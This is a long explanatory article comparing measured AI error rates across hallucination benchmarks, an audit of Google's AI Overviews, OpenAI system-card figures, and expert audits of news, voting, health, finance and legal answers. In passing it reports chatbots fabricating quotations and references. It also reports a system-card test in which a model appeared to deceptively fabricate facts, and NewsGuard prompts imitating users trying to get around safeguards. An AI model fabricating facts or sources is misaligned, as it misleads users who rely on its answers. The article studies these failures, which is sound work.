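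Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's overall scores at two other high effort settings were 43 and 44. If its score at maximum effort was similar, it got about 63% of questions right and about 19% wrong. The company also reports that Astra was no less accurate than Sol. Sol would then have got at most about 63% right and at least a third wrong.

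In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with a 3,000-question version, after removing questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the current leader, with 79% correct and an overall score of 67. The difference between the two figures means that the model answered about 12% of all questions incorrectly, which implies a hallucination rate of about 57%.

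| Model | Version | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | v1 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Astra (maximum effort) | v1 | about 63% | 51% | about 19% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |

Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Astra but a lower share of wrong answers, because the hallucination rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and Fable 5.2 has fewer of those. Fable 5.2 also took a newer version of the test, on which most models score lower, so the comparison probably understates its advantage.

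A low hallucination rate also doesn't show that a model is useful. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the original test, at 1%. A model can get a rate that low by declining to answer nearly every question it doesn't know the answer to, even if it knows very little.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4% on the new version, so it is wrong on at most about 4% of all questions, a third of Fable 5.2's share. But settings of Fable 5.2 hold the top three overall scores, the lowest of which is 64. Gemini 4 Carbon therefore scored no higher than 64, and with so few errors, it can have answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly. It must have abstained or answered incompletely on most of the rest.

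Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If Gemini 4 Carbon gets 60% right and about 2% wrong, Fable 5.2 leads 67 to 58 when each error loses one point, but trails 50 to 19 when each error loses five. Users who check every answer may prefer Fable because it gets more right, while those who can't check have good reason to prefer Gemini because it abstains more often.

These figures are still a poor guide to chatbots' error rates. The questions are hard, and under Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, models answer them without tools, while many chatbots can search. Memorised questions do not seem to be a serious problem. When the company compared 86 models' scores on public and private questions, the average difference was 0.2 points.

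Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its main ranking of models, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucinations. This partly does what OpenAI's researchers asked for, since wrong guesses now somewhat lower a model's score in a prominent ranking.

### The test of Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews can draw on web pages, so they don't have to rely on a model's memory. The New York Times commissioned a test of them from the startup Oumi, which entered SimpleQA questions as Google searches. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in total, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. It ran one round in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model wrote the overviews, and another in February 2026, after the switch to Gemini 3. The share of correct overviews rose from 85% to 91%.

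In *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, Webb (2026) describes a program that entered each question, took a screenshot of the overview, converted it to text and collected the passages the overview linked to. GPT-5 then compared the overview with SimpleQA's reference answer, and Oumi's model, HallOumi++, checked whether the linked passages supported each claim.

"Correct" refers only to the answer to the question asked. An overview that gives the right year for a museum's opening but adds a false statement about its founder still counts as correct. The 91% is therefore an upper limit on the share of overviews with no factual errors.

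Some wrong answers came from misreading a good source. Google found the website that lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but the overview stated that there was no record of his induction. It also found the right tourism site for Goldsboro, North Carolina, but named the wrong river. It gave the opening year of the Bob Marley Museum as 1987 instead of 1986, and linked to a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information.

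While accuracy improved, the links became less useful for checking answers. The Decoder reports that the share of correct answers not fully backed by the linked pages rose from 37% to 56%. In Oumi's own chart, these percentages are shares of all overviews, right or wrong, for 158 questions that Oumi could compare across both rounds. Among correct overviews alone, the share not fully backed rose from about 42% to about 60%.

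A change of that size on 158 questions is unlikely to be due to chance. Accuracy on the same questions rose from 89% to 94%. That gain is only about eight answers and could be due to chance, although accuracy also rose between the full rounds.

In the February round, Oumi could assess 1,609 overviews in full, and 39% of them were both correct and fully supported. It could not fully assess the other searches, in some cases because the overview linked to whole pages or PDFs instead of marked passages. Those overviews may be better or worse supported than the ones Oumi assessed.

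Oumi could not see all the text that Google's model had processed. The model may have used a different part of the linked page, or a page that the overview did not list. Even so, a reader will have trouble verifying the answer if the link leads to a passage that doesn't contain the claim.

Google's spokesperson, Ned Adriance, said the study had "serious holes". The company objected that some of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong and that its questions do not resemble what people search for. It prefers a version with about a quarter of the questions, which its own researchers have checked. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about three percentage points of each other.

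That reply could make the first objection seem less important than it is. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong and Google's overviews were right each time, the overviews' error rate would be about 6% instead of 9%. A third of the apparent errors would disappear, although accuracy would rise only from about 91% to 94%.

Google is also right that the questions are unusual. SimpleQA consists of questions that at least one AI model failed during screening, so they are harder than a typical search. They were also designed for models without internet access, which makes them easier for a search engine. Most importantly, each question has one short answer. Searches for advice or explanations usually don't, and overviews may make errors there that this test would not detect. The rate for everyday searches could therefore be higher or lower than 9%.

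The automated graders are a smaller concern. Oumi checked their judgements by hand, and on 25 correct overviews HallOumi++ made no false positive judgements and about 3% false negative ones. That sample is small, and Oumi has an interest in reporting that such checkers work because it sells tools for building them. But grading a short answer against a reference is much easier than finding the answer, and modest grading errors would not account for all of a 19-percentage-point rise.

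The Decoder points out another gap in the study, which didn't test what users would have learned from the ordinary links. Those pages contain errors too, and people misread them. The test measures how often the overviews are wrong, but not whether they leave people worse informed than a search without overviews would.

### Prompts from ChatGPT

OpenAI can test its models on questions people really ask because it has their conversations. It removes identifying details, has the new model write a response, and has a grader model with web access check its claims.

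For GPT-5, OpenAI also asked people to judge claims that the grader had extracted, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims. OpenAI staff examined the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did. This is some reason to trust the grader over hurried human checkers.

Even so, a 25% disagreement rate is much larger than the 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims that the grader marked wrong. Unless the checked claims were unusually hard to judge, a different grader could have produced a very different error rate. Comparisons between models are more reliable, because the same grader's biases affect both. The grader marked gpt-5-main's claims wrong 26% less often than GPT-4o's, and found major errors in 44% fewer of its responses.

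The claim-level and response-level error rates can be far apart, as they were for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and one can improve much more than the other. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct", but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the gap to GPT-5.5's tendency to make more claims per response.

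The figure for claims is loosely worded and probably means 23% fewer wrong claims, because a model that is already right 90% of the time cannot become 23% more likely to be right. If so, we can estimate how much longer the answers became.

If GPT-5.4 made ten claims per response and got 10% of them wrong, and errors were independent, about 65% of its responses would contain at least one error. With 23% fewer errors, GPT-5.5 would get 7.7% of its claims wrong, and about 55% of its ten-claim responses would contain an error. At about 12.5 claims per response, that share would rise to 63%, a relative reduction of only 3% from GPT-5.4's 65%, so making a quarter more claims per response would cancel nearly all the improvement in this example.

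This helps users who want background, since they get more statements and a larger share of them are true. But users who need every statement to be right are hardly better off, and they have more to check.

However, the same card includes a test for deceptive behaviour on prompts representative of ChatGPT use, in which GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false alarms, and planned to investigate.

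### Hard prompts and what they leave out

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) reports results on the same three sets of hard prompts (fact-heavy, user-flagged and high-stakes) as OpenAI's August 2026 card. GPT-5.5 Instant did significantly better than GPT-5.3 Instant on all three, particularly the high-stakes prompts.

OpenAI reported in August that GPT-5.6 Sol reduced errors by roughly a further 60% on every set. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, which became available at the same time, cut errors by more than 60% on the high-stakes set but by only about 30% on the other two.

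A 60% reduction could take a model's error rate from 10% to 4% or from 1% to 0.4%, a difference that matters a great deal when deciding how much to check. Even the absolute rates from these sets would not be enough to decide that, because OpenAI chose prompts on which its models were most likely to hallucinate, to make small improvements visible.

The user-flagged set is also biased in favour of new models. An older and a newer model might each fail on 10% of prompts, with unrelated failures. If testers reran both on the prompts the older model had failed, it would probably repeat many of its mistakes, while the newer one would fail on about 10%. The newer model would look far better without being any more accurate overall.

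This bias cannot explain all of Sol's improvement, because the reduction was also about 60% on the fact-heavy prompts, which OpenAI did not choose for earlier models' failures. For GPT-5.5, the flagged conversations are the only factuality test in the system card, so the evidence for its per-claim improvement is weaker.

Flagged conversations also contain only errors that somebody noticed. If users tend to catch invented book titles and miss wrong dosages, a model can improve on this set by inventing fewer titles, even if it gets just as many dosages wrong. The high-stakes prompts partly make up for this, because the grader looks for errors whether or not a user has spotted them.

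### The launch figures for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card goes back to using only user-flagged conversations. It measures whether a response contains any error and whether it repeats the error the user flagged. The second measure is useful because a model can replace a known mistake with a new one. OpenAI reports that Astra made "substantially fewer factual errors" than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The improvement was largest at very low reasoning settings. Many people use ChatGPT at these settings, so they may benefit more than those who choose maximum effort.

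The announcement on OpenAI's blog gave percentages, but OpenAI briefly changed them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page from September 3. The first copy showed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that afternoon the page showed 2% and 9.4%, and by the next day OpenAI had restored the original figures.

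An OpenAI spokesperson said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run. That is a reasonable explanation, but a variation of a few points is as large as Astra's error rate itself. The first pair of figures implies that Astra made 66% fewer errors than Sol, and the second implies 79% fewer. Both pairs support the claim that Astra is better, but they don't establish its error rate precisely.

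Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details" about the hallucination test and omits the number of test items. Without that number, outsiders can't estimate how much of a difference between two models might be due to chance. The blog states that its scores are the highest achieved at any effort setting, so they may overstate how well the model performs for most users.

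Less than a week after the launch, Artificial Analysis published a hallucination rate of 51% for the same model. That rate covers only the questions that Astra did not answer correctly. Over all the questions, the rate is about 19%, on a hard test that Astra took without search. The choice of questions and the use of search could easily explain the remaining gap between 19% and 4.2%, but OpenAI has published too little about its own test for anyone to check.

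## Expert audits of news, civic, health, legal and financial answers

Journalists, fact-checkers and other specialists have tested chatbots on questions from their own fields and graded the answers. An answer about postal voting or pensions can run to several paragraphs and still fail because it leaves out one deadline. These audits can catch omissions that a test with one-line answers would miss, but the graders have to decide how much an answer must contain. Failure rates in the audits range from 0% to 57%, partly because the graders decided this differently.

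### News

The 45% that Pew's newsletter quoted comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the BBC led with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Working in 14 languages, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", came from audience searches, and the organisers did not select them for difficulty. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's reporting where possible.

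The broadcasters had 271 journalists grade 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one. The journalists rated accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added a slant that its source lacked. An accuracy issue counted as "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader.

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers and an issue of some kind in 81%. The most common significant problem was sourcing (31%), followed by inaccurate facts or quotations (20%) and missing context (14%). An answer could fail on sourcing even if all its facts were right, because the journalists also marked down answers that gave no direct link.

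Gemini accounts for much of the headline figure. Significant issues appeared in 76% of its answers, mostly in sourcing, compared with an average of about 34% for the other three assistants. All four had significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of their answers, so Gemini's facts were about as reliable as its competitors', but readers would have had much more trouble checking them.

Many of the factual errors were outdated statements. Several assistants named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, and one Copilot answer did so while also giving the date he died. Copilot also described a bird flu vaccine trial as under way, based on a BBC article from 2006. Of the answers that quoted someone directly, 12% had a significant problem with the quotation. In an answer about a refuse collectors' strike in Birmingham, Perplexity altered one quotation and apparently made up two others.

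Accuracy varied far more between questions than between assistants. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. That toll had kept rising, and assistants often combine articles from different days. Assistants also did badly on questions that call for judgement. For example, 40% of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" had a significant issue.

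The graders worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for readers and want more control over how chatbots use their articles, so they had some reason to be strict. Project teams reviewed every significant issue, but they also belonged to the broadcasters. The journalists had far more time than a normal reader, and some reported that checking a single answer could take several hours.

The BBC had run an earlier round on its own in December 2024. In the BBC's results alone, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds, and the share with a significant accuracy issue fell from 31% to 25%. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, the drop in significant issues overall is probably too large to be due to chance, but the drop in accuracy issues could be. The BBC used paid versions of some assistants in the first round and free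 ones in the second, which would make the improvement look smaller. But the second round probably had fewer questions about developing stories, which would make it look larger.

The EBU said in its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which covered an EBU event in July 2026, still relied on the October 2025 figures. The broadcasters tested ChatGPT when it was running GPT-4o, so the 45% figure applies to products that are now several generations old.

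### News questions built on falsehoods

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tests whether chatbots repeat false claims that are already circulating. Desmarais describes its August 2025 audit in *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?* NewsGuard wrote three prompts for each of ten false claims: a neutral question about the claim, a prompt that assumed it was true, and a prompt that imitated a malicious user trying to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

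On average, the ten chatbots repeated the false claim in the prompt about 35% of the time. Claude did so in 10% of its answers, Gemini in 17%, ChatGPT in 40% and Inflection's Pi in 57%. Each chatbot received only 30 prompts, three for each of ten claims, so Claude's 10% represents three answers, and one more failure would have raised it to 13%.

The 35% better measures how chatbots respond when someone asks about a false story they have already seen. It is a poor guide to how often ordinary news questions get wrong answers, because most people who ask about the news are not trying to produce propaganda. One of the claims, that the speaker of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep, came from a fabricated news report with AI-generated audio. Six chatbots repeated it as fact.

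The EBU report cites a NewsGuard finding that chatbots declined to answer 31% of NewsGuard's prompts in August 2024 and none a year later. This helps to explain the failures, because answering more prompts could raise the rate of false answers even if chatbots had become no worse at recognising false claims. Refusals also fell in the broadcasters' tests, from 3% in the BBC's first round to 0.5% in the second.

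Chatbots did better in a newer test. In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). According to Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The claims and the set of chatbots had changed since the 2025 test, so the two tests don't measure a trend.

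That same month, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models gave misinformation when asked about fake images and false claims spreading online. This happened both before and after the charity published its own corrections.

### Voting

People who ask how to vote usually have no false story in mind, but they need every step of the answer to be right. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models in June 2026 for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation. The researchers wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading ones for each of ten US states. They asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish, with web search enabled, for a total of 2,400 answers.

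The researchers first used official sources to write a full answer to each ordinary question, including deadlines, exceptions and pending changes. A language model then compared the chatbots' answers with these reference answers and flagged possible problems, and seven analysts decided how to classify each chatbot answer.

Of the ordinary English answers, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate. The report's summary counts only the outdated and inaccurate answers, 12% in all, as able to mislead voters in a way that matters. But the analysts' coding rules define an incomplete answer as one whose core is correct but with which a voter "could hit a failure", such as a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. By that definition, the share is 29%. The examples suggest that the true share is between the two, because some incomplete answers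 left out only a useful detail, while others failed to mention that a voter without identification could cast a provisional ballot.

GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%. The other four models scored between 61% and 66%. Each model answered 150 ordinary questions in English, so GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini could be chance, but its lead over the rest almost certainly isn't. (Muse Spark, Meta's model, came last, but the researchers had to question it by hand through Meta's chatbot, while they reached the others through a programming interface.)

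Recent changes in the law caused some of the worst results. In Arizona, voters have five calendar days after the election to fix a problem with their signature, but every model except Gemini gave the old deadline of five *business* days in at least one answer. In Pennsylvania, all six models said in at least one language that a missing or wrong date on the envelope could invalidate a postal ballot, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025. A voter who compared two chatbots might well have got the same wrong answer from both and believed it because they agreed.

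In Ohio, accuracy ranged from 83% for the best model to 30% for the worst, while in Arizona the gap was only 23 points and no model exceeded 70%. The researchers suggest that where all models do poorly, up-to-date information is hard to find online, and where only some do, the problem is the weaker models. Choosing a better model helps mainly in the second case.

Models also did better when a question was more specific. Utah asks postal voters for a four-digit identification number, but will still count a ballot without it if the signature matches. When the researchers asked specifically about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. They also asked broader questions about postal voting, as a voter who didn't know the rule would have to. Of the 36 answers to those questions, nine mentioned the number, and four of those nine explained that a matching signature would be enough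 without it.

In Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers fell to 55%. About two-thirds of that drop came from omissions, even though the Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones.

The models did much better on the leading questions, which contained false or misleading claims about elections. They refuted the claim in 91% of English answers and affirmed it in 1%. The choice of topics may explain the difference from NewsGuard's 35%. ISD chose controversies that news media and fact-checkers had already covered at length, while NewsGuard found that chatbots fail where only propagandists have written about a topic. The models did worse on vaguer claims, and five of the six failed to refute one about "ballot harvesting" in North Carolina. A language model graded these answers mainly on how they handled the claim, so an answer could count as a refutation and still get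 a detail wrong.

### Four figures for the same election

Innovating for the Public Good, a non-profit, commissioned an audit of chatbot answers about the 2026 midterms, covering 63 competitive races. By late October, the audit included 151,872 answers from seven chatbots and AI search tools, according to Gardner, in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's report on the audit.

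Error rates varied widely around the average. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. If all seven systems answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

At the other extreme, the States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* reports no verifiable factual errors in answers from ChatGPT or Google's AI in early 2026. In a preliminary round in late 2025, the group had found error rates of 8.2% and 6.9%. The group asked routine questions about registration, polling places and election dates. Many of the error-free answers were still incomplete, and some did not direct voters to their state's official website.

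The published failure rates for American elections are 0%, 5.9%, 13.9% and 29%. Much of the difference comes from what each group counted. The ISD test and the October audit, run by separate teams, found similar rates of outdated or inaccurate answers (12% and 13.9%). The 29% also includes omissions, the 5.9% covers only errors that could mislead a voter, and the 0% covers verifiable errors in answers to simpler questions.

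### The same question on different days

The ISD researchers asked each question once per model and language, and they warn that a model can give a materially different answer the next time. Full Fact designed the benchmark in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* to catch such changes. Its fact-checkers and data scientists asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, which comes to roughly 1,500 answers per chatbot. They graded the answers on factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and support for informed civic participation.

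The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact calls the results mixed and gives no overall failure rate. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave one rule for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In a handful of cases a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

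Suppose a chatbot answers a question about voter ID correctly on four days out of five. An auditor who asks once will probably record a success, yet one voter in five will get a wrong answer. Over hundreds of questions, asking each one once can still give about the right overall accuracy rate, but it can't show which questions the chatbot answers reliably. A careful user can also learn from inconsistency, since two contradictory answers can't both be right. Consistent answers can still be wrong, because a model that relies on an old web page may give the same wrong deadline every day.

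The Open Data Institute also found that answers to questions about British public services varied greatly in quality. All the models in its CitizenQuery-UK benchmark had what it calls a "long tail" of unreliable answers, so a model with a good average score can still give someone a bad answer. The institute gives the example of someone asking what capital gains tax is, a question that leaves no room for inaccuracy.

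### Health

In a health audit published in *BMJ Open* in 2026, researchers rated half of the chatbot answers "problematic". According to BMJ Group's press release, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, they gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 prompts each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance.

The researchers counted an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to a potentially ineffective treatment, or to harm if followed without professional guidance. They also looked for false balance, in which a chatbot gives scientific and unscientific claims equal standing. They rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic.

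The researchers chose subjects already prone to misinformation and wrote the prompts to "strain" the chatbots towards bad advice. They acknowledge that this may have overstated how common problematic answers are. The approach is reasonable for finding weaknesses, but the 50% figure does not mean that half of all health answers are unsafe.

Open-ended prompts, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the about 50 highly problematic answers. The rest came from closed prompts, which usually had one correct answer. If the researchers used equally many prompts of each kind, about 32% of open-ended answers were highly problematic, compared with about 8% of closed ones. A list gives a chatbot several chances to include a bad suggestion, so the difference is partly due to longer answers having higher error rates when each answer is rated as a whole.

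The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. Much official guidance contradicts the widespread misinformation about vaccines and cancer, which may explain the better answers. The ISD researchers suggested the same explanation for why chatbots handled famous election falsehoods well.

The models refused only two of the 250 prompts and rarely included caveats, so readers had little in the text to warn them which half of the answers to distrust. The tests took place in February 2025, 14 months before publication, and all five companies have released new models since. The audit's findings about open-ended questions and weakly covered subjects are therefore likely to stay accurate longer than its 50% figure.

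### Personal finance

The highest failure rate comes from a much more recent test by Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advisers. Saturn put 121 questions about debt, student loans, mortgages, pensions, inheritance tax and retirement planning to 18 models, asking each question five times. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that the 17 models still in service failed 57% of the time.

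To pass, an answer had to contain every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required. Omissions accounted for 55.5% of failures (about 32% of all answers). Of the failures, 18.4% lacked a required figure, limit or deadline, and 37.1% were incomplete in some other way. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% of failures (about 3.5% of all answers) and outdated rules for 2.3% (about 1.3% of all answers). It would therefore be misleading to describe the answers as wrong most of the time, though many of the incomplete ones could still be costly.

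Long answers are more likely to fail an all-or-nothing standard, just as they are more likely to count as wrong in a response-level error rate. If a model supplies each required element correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will pass 53% of questions that require six elements, 43% of those that require eight and 12% of those that require 20. Saturn's pass rates were 54% on its easiest questions, 43% overall and 12% on its hardest, which were multi-part problems with interacting tax rules. The match is partly luck, because real errors cluster and the numbers of elements are invented. But the calculation shows that a pass rate can fall sharply on hard questions even if the model is just as accurate on each part of the answer.

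The models failed 46% of the easiest questions, which covered general financial literacy and required no calculation. This also suggests that the marking was strict. Saturn has a commercial reason to set a strict standard, because its customers are human advisers, who compete with free chatbots. An adviser marked against the same checklist might fail some questions too.

Saturn applied the same standard to every model, so comparisons between them are more informative than the 57%. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. Claude Opus 5, a paid model, did best, failing 39% of the time overall and 67% on the hard questions. The best free model, a version of ChatGPT-5.6 Luna, failed 56% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5, also free, did worst of all the models, failing 82% of the time. These models were current in 2026, so their age can't explain the failures, though it might explain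 those in the news and health audits.

### Law and consumer rights

The best-known legal audit, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford, 2024), put more than 200 legal questions to paid research tools for lawyers from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which retrieve cases and statutes before writing an answer. The study counted an answer as a hallucination if the answer misstated the law or cited a source that did not support what it said. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

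GPT-4, which had to answer from memory, did worse. So retrieval from a professional legal library reduced errors but did not eliminate them, even though some of the questions were routine legal research. Others were deliberately harder, including some that contained a false premise. The rates describe 2024 products and shouldn't be applied to current ones. The definition is still useful because it covers both the invented cases that have embarrassed lawyers in court and real cases cited for something they did not decide.

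The British consumer organisation Which? tested six AI tools on subjects including health, money, law and travel. All six made factual errors, according to the technology news site DIGIT. Which? found the tools very useful for basic research but criticised recurring mistakes, such as a wrong figure for the Isa allowance, the amount that people in the UK can put into tax-free savings each year.

Several of its examples concern rules with conditions. Which? reports that Copilot said passengers are always entitled to a full refund when a flight is cancelled or delayed, which is false. ChatGPT said travel insurance is mandatory for visits to countries in Europe's Schengen area, but this is true only for people travelling on a visa. Both answers presented a conditional rule as universal, as did the answers that Full Fact criticised for ignoring differences within the United Kingdom. In such cases,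 a reader can ask a follow-up question about whether the rule applies to everyone.

### Comparing the subjects

| Task | Tested | Failure rate | What counted as a failure | Difficulty of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (EBU) | May–June 2025 | 45%; 20% for accuracy alone | A significant issue with accuracy, sourcing, context, opinion or slant | Real audience questions, from simple facts to fast-moving stories |
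| False news claims (NewsGuard, from Desmarais) | August 2025 | 35% | Repeating the false claim | Hard: many prompts were leading or malicious |
| Voting in ten states, in English (de la Fuente and colleagues) | June 2026 | 29%; 12% outdated or inaccurate | Incomplete, unclear, outdated or inaccurate | Fairly hard: many rules had changed recently |
| False election claims, in English (de la Fuente and colleagues) | June 2026 | 9% | Not refuting the claim | Leading, but mostly about well-known controversies |
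| Voting logistics (Bot Mutiny) | October 2026 | 13.9%; 5.9% could mislead a voter | Outdated or inaccurate | Common voter questions |
| Routine voting questions (States United Democracy Center) | Early 2026 | 0% | A verifiable factual error | Easy |
| Health (BMJ Group) | February 2025 | 50%; 20% highly problematic | Could plausibly lead to ineffective treatment or harm | Hard: prompts designed to strain the chatbots |
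| Personal finance (Randall) | 2026 | 57% | Any required figure, rule, warning or deadline missing or wrong | Mixed, from general knowledge to multi-part tax problems |
| Legal research tools (Magesh and colleagues) | 2024 | 17–33% | A false statement of law, or a source that does not support the claim | Mixed, including false premises |

The order of the rows in the table can depend on how each audit defined a failure, so it doesn't show that chatbots are worst at finance and best at elections. Finance has a higher failure rate than news, 57% to 45%. If the broadcasters had counted minor issues, as Saturn counted any missing element, the rate for news would have been 81%. It is unclear which rate would be higher if both had counted only false statements, because nearly two-fifths of Saturn's failures fall outside the four error types that Randall lists.

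The rows also differ in the age of the systems and in who chose the questions. The health audit used models from early 2025 and prompts designed to make them fail, while States United used newer systems and routine questions. The 50-point gap between the two results could exist even if chatbots were equally good at both subjects.

Comparisons within a single audit are safer because the graders and the standard stay the same. They repeatedly show that chatbots do better on stable facts with one answer than on questions that are open-ended, conditional or about recent changes. The broadcasters found this for news, the *BMJ Open* researchers found part of it for health, and Saturn's results fell sharply on complicated questions. The difference between English and Spanish answers about voting is also well founded, since the questions and models were the same.

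Omissions were more common than inventions in every audit that counted the two separately. In the ISD test, 16% of ordinary English answers were incomplete or unclear and 6% were inaccurate. In Saturn's test, incomplete answers were about nine times as common as invented rules. Checking an answer sentence by sentence tends to miss omissions, so a reader who wants to find them has to read a whole official page on the subject.

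Chatbots differ within an audit, but those differences do not carry over well to other audits. Claude repeated the fewest falsehoods in NewsGuard's 2025 audit but had the highest error rate that Bot Mutiny reports for the 2026 midterms. In Saturn's test, one Claude model came first and another came last. ChatGPT had the second-lowest score of the six tools that Which? tested, yet one of its newer models led the ISD ranking. A brand covers many models and settings, so a good result for one of them on news is weak evidence of how well another will answer a tax question.

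## Checks of citations and long research reports

A deep research report usually comes with dozens of links, which let readers check it in ways they can't check a bare answer. Researchers have checked hundreds of thousands of links and tens of thousands of claims. Their results depend heavily on whether they asked if a source exists, if it contains the claim, or if the claim is true.

### Existence, support and truth

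Suppose a report states that a new bypass cut traffic in a town centre by 30%, and links to an evaluation by the county council. If the model made up the web address, the source doesn't exist, though traffic may well have fallen by 30%. If the evaluation exists but gives 30% only as a forecast from before the road opened, the source doesn't support the claim. If the evaluation reports a fall of 30%, but the council later withdrew the figure because of a broken traffic counter, a real source supports a false claim.

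The checks also differ in how much work they take. A program can test a link in about a second, but testing support means reading the source, and testing truth means looking beyond it, because a cited source may itself be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, as Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepFact*. Many published figures therefore measure only whether a source exists or whether it supports the claim. For example, Petrova (2026) reports in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries* that about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews lacks support from its cited source, but this doesn't mean that one in nine is false.

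A system can also get facts right while rarely citing sources for them. *DREAM* (2026) scores factuality and citation integrity separately. Tongyi Deep Research, an open-source system, scored 55.1 for factuality but 1.0 for citation integrity because its reports rarely tied a claim to a particular source. Readers would have to find the evidence for most of its claims themselves.

### Invented references

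Early studies of citations mainly checked whether the cited sources existed, because ChatGPT invented so many of them. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 84 short papers on 42 topics and looked up all 636 references. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were invented.

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, repeated the exercise with GPT-4o in June 2025. They asked for six literature reviews on three mental disorders and received 176 references, of which 35 (20%) were invented. Another 64 were real but contained an error, such as the wrong year or volume. These 99 references make up 56% of the total, although the paper's abstract gives the share as "nearly two-thirds".

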